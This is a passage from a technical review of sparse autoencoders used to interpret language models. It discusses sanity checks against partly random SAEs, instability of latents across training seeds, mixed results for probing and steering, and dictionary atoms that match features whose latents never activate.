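*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. It began with synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right L0.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. A feature counted as recovered if an atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK recovered 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a second dataset, where the most common features appeared on 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the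 most frequent.

The first dataset is an unusually hard case. With 32 times as many random atoms as dimensions, Donoho and Tanner's threshold for non-negative codes is about 16 active atoms in 100 dimensions. With 20 active, even exact L1 minimisation with the true dictionary would get most of the codes wrong. TopK's success shows that an SAE can still learn the atoms, so the others failed because of their design or training. None of these SAEs had an L1 penalty, so the results are little evidence of how an SAE with one would have done. They do show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

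For the language model Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors stay random, while the atoms and thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

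These are the headline results, on scales where higher is better:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The atoms in a soft-frozen SAE are only partly random. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any particular feature, but after a 37-degree turn it can have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal. This baseline was motivated by the observation that, in ordinary training, the loss levels off early, while the atoms are still near their random starting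 points.

The comparison covered L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, so all three are open to the objection. SAEs with soft-frozen atoms explained as much variance as fully trained L1 SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, so the fully trained SAEs may or may not have learned them.

Barez and colleagues recommend more specific tests for each latent. Switching it off should remove the concept it is said to represent from the model's answers, activating it alone should produce that concept, and neither should affect much else. They also advise researchers to describe an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the model's true features. These tests are a sensible standard, but the editing results show that an average score on a causal test can be as uninformative as an average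 score on explanations.

### Variation between training runs

If latents match the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn mostly the same latents. But Barez and colleagues, citing Paulo and Belrose, report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when only the random seed changes. Latents that activate often and have a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot.

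The exact share of latents that SAEs have in common depends on how a match is defined. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) require both the encoder vectors and the atoms to match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. By this strict test, three TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M shared fewer than 2% of their live latents.

Adding a small squared penalty on the SAE's weights, as in ridge regression, raised the share to about 35%. It also killed most of the latents, leaving only 1,699 at k = 40, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from this reduction, and that an SAE that started with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

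They found the same instability in L1 SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Fewer than 2% of live latents were shared across three seeds, and the weight penalty raised this to 22.5%. The cause therefore seems more general than the choice between L1 and TopK. Many dictionaries have nearly the same combined reconstruction and sparsity loss, and training settles on one of them. Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs must agree under certain conditions, but real reconstruction errors are far too large for the theorem to apply.

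Two SAEs can learn different latents even if every latent is correct. If a model had 100,000 features and each SAE found a random 16,000 of them, two SAEs would share only about 16% of their latents. This could explain why frequent latents are more stable, since they reduce the error most and training would favour them in every SAE. But we would see the same pattern if the rare latents were artefacts of training.

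The most readable latents can recur even in a different language model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random start, then trained an L1 SAE on its activations. The closest matches in the second SAE had correlations of 0.91 for their Arabic latent, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64 text, measured across about 41 million tokens. They had picked these latents for being easy to analyse, so the typical latent probably has a weaker match.

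### Probing and steering

Readable latents should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in a model's activations (probing) or pushing its output towards one (steering), but results have been mixed. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE latents did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over good probes on the raw activations. Because a probe only has to find one known concept, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation vector, Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when researchers already know what they are looking for. They see SAEs as tools for discovering which concepts the activations contain.

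Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs (including ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty) and six levels of sparsity. To steer with a latent, they added a multiple of its atom to the model's activations as it generated text. A language model then graded the text on whether it contained the concept, followed the instructions and was fluent.

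Interpretability and steering were only weakly related. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. The correlation was 0.36 for L1 SAEs, close to the 0.39 for TopK and 0.42 for JumpReLU. For Gated SAEs it was −0.20, but with 18 SAEs of each design this could be chance. The correlation seemed to depend more on sparsity than on design, since it was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and had disappeared by an L0 of 520.

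One likely reason is that many latents describe the input well but have little effect on the output. Wang and colleagues therefore selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. The result partly defends SAEs, because it shows that they contain useful latents that random selection misses. But among the selected latents, interpretability no longer predicted steering scores.

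Jedryszek and Crook also found that ordinary latents rarely steer text as their explanations suggest. With a plain TopK SAE, a language model judged that 57 of 900 steering attempts (6.3%) moved the text towards the expected concept. With the weight penalty, 72 of 555 did (13.0%), but this excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures gives 8%. The average interpretability score hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the improvement.

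### Atoms that match but never activate

Even when the true features are known, researchers can overestimate how many of them an SAE has found. The usual test is whether some atom has a high cosine similarity to the feature's direction, but this doesn't test the encoder. The atom may point the right way while its latent stays off when the feature is present, for example because of absorption.

In the toy network with 22 represented features, Bal looked for recovered features whose latents stayed off when the feature was present. By the usual test, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, the TopK SAE with k = 4 had recovered all 22. But for two of them, the matching latent was off in all 500 inputs that contained only that feature, even though the atoms' cosine similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In a deliberately worse SAE with k = 13, this happened for 3 of the 18 recovered features. An earlier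 run of the k = 13 SAE gave 17 out of 22, but it counted every feature's closest atom, including many below the threshold.

Pairs of opposite features explain all five cases. The toy network saves space by giving some pairs of features nearly opposite directions, so an atom that matches one feature has a cosine similarity close to −1 with the other. The test ignores the sign, so a single atom counts as a match for both features, but its latent can only activate for one of them because SAE codes have no negative entries. Forcing the atom in the negative direction produced the second feature, with little effect on the others. Someone could therefore use the atom to steer the second feature, but could not use its latent to detect it.

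Bal calls this a structural problem that better training does not remove, but part of it may come from the test. Each feature appears on 5% of inputs with a random strength between 0 and 1. Missing two features completely would alone add about 0.033 to an SAE's average squared error, assuming their directions had a length of about 1. The SAEs with k = 4 had a total error of about 0.011, so they must represent the two features in some other way, most likely with other atoms that a sign-sensitive test might find.

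All the toy SAEs in this test were TopK, but the mechanism would be the same in an L1 SAE because it depends on non-negative codes and a test that ignores signs, not on the penalty. Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using sets of example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and the latent for one of those seven never activated. The same atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Each concept direction was a rough estimate from eight positive and eight negative sentences, so the poor matches may be due to these estimates as much as to the dictionary.
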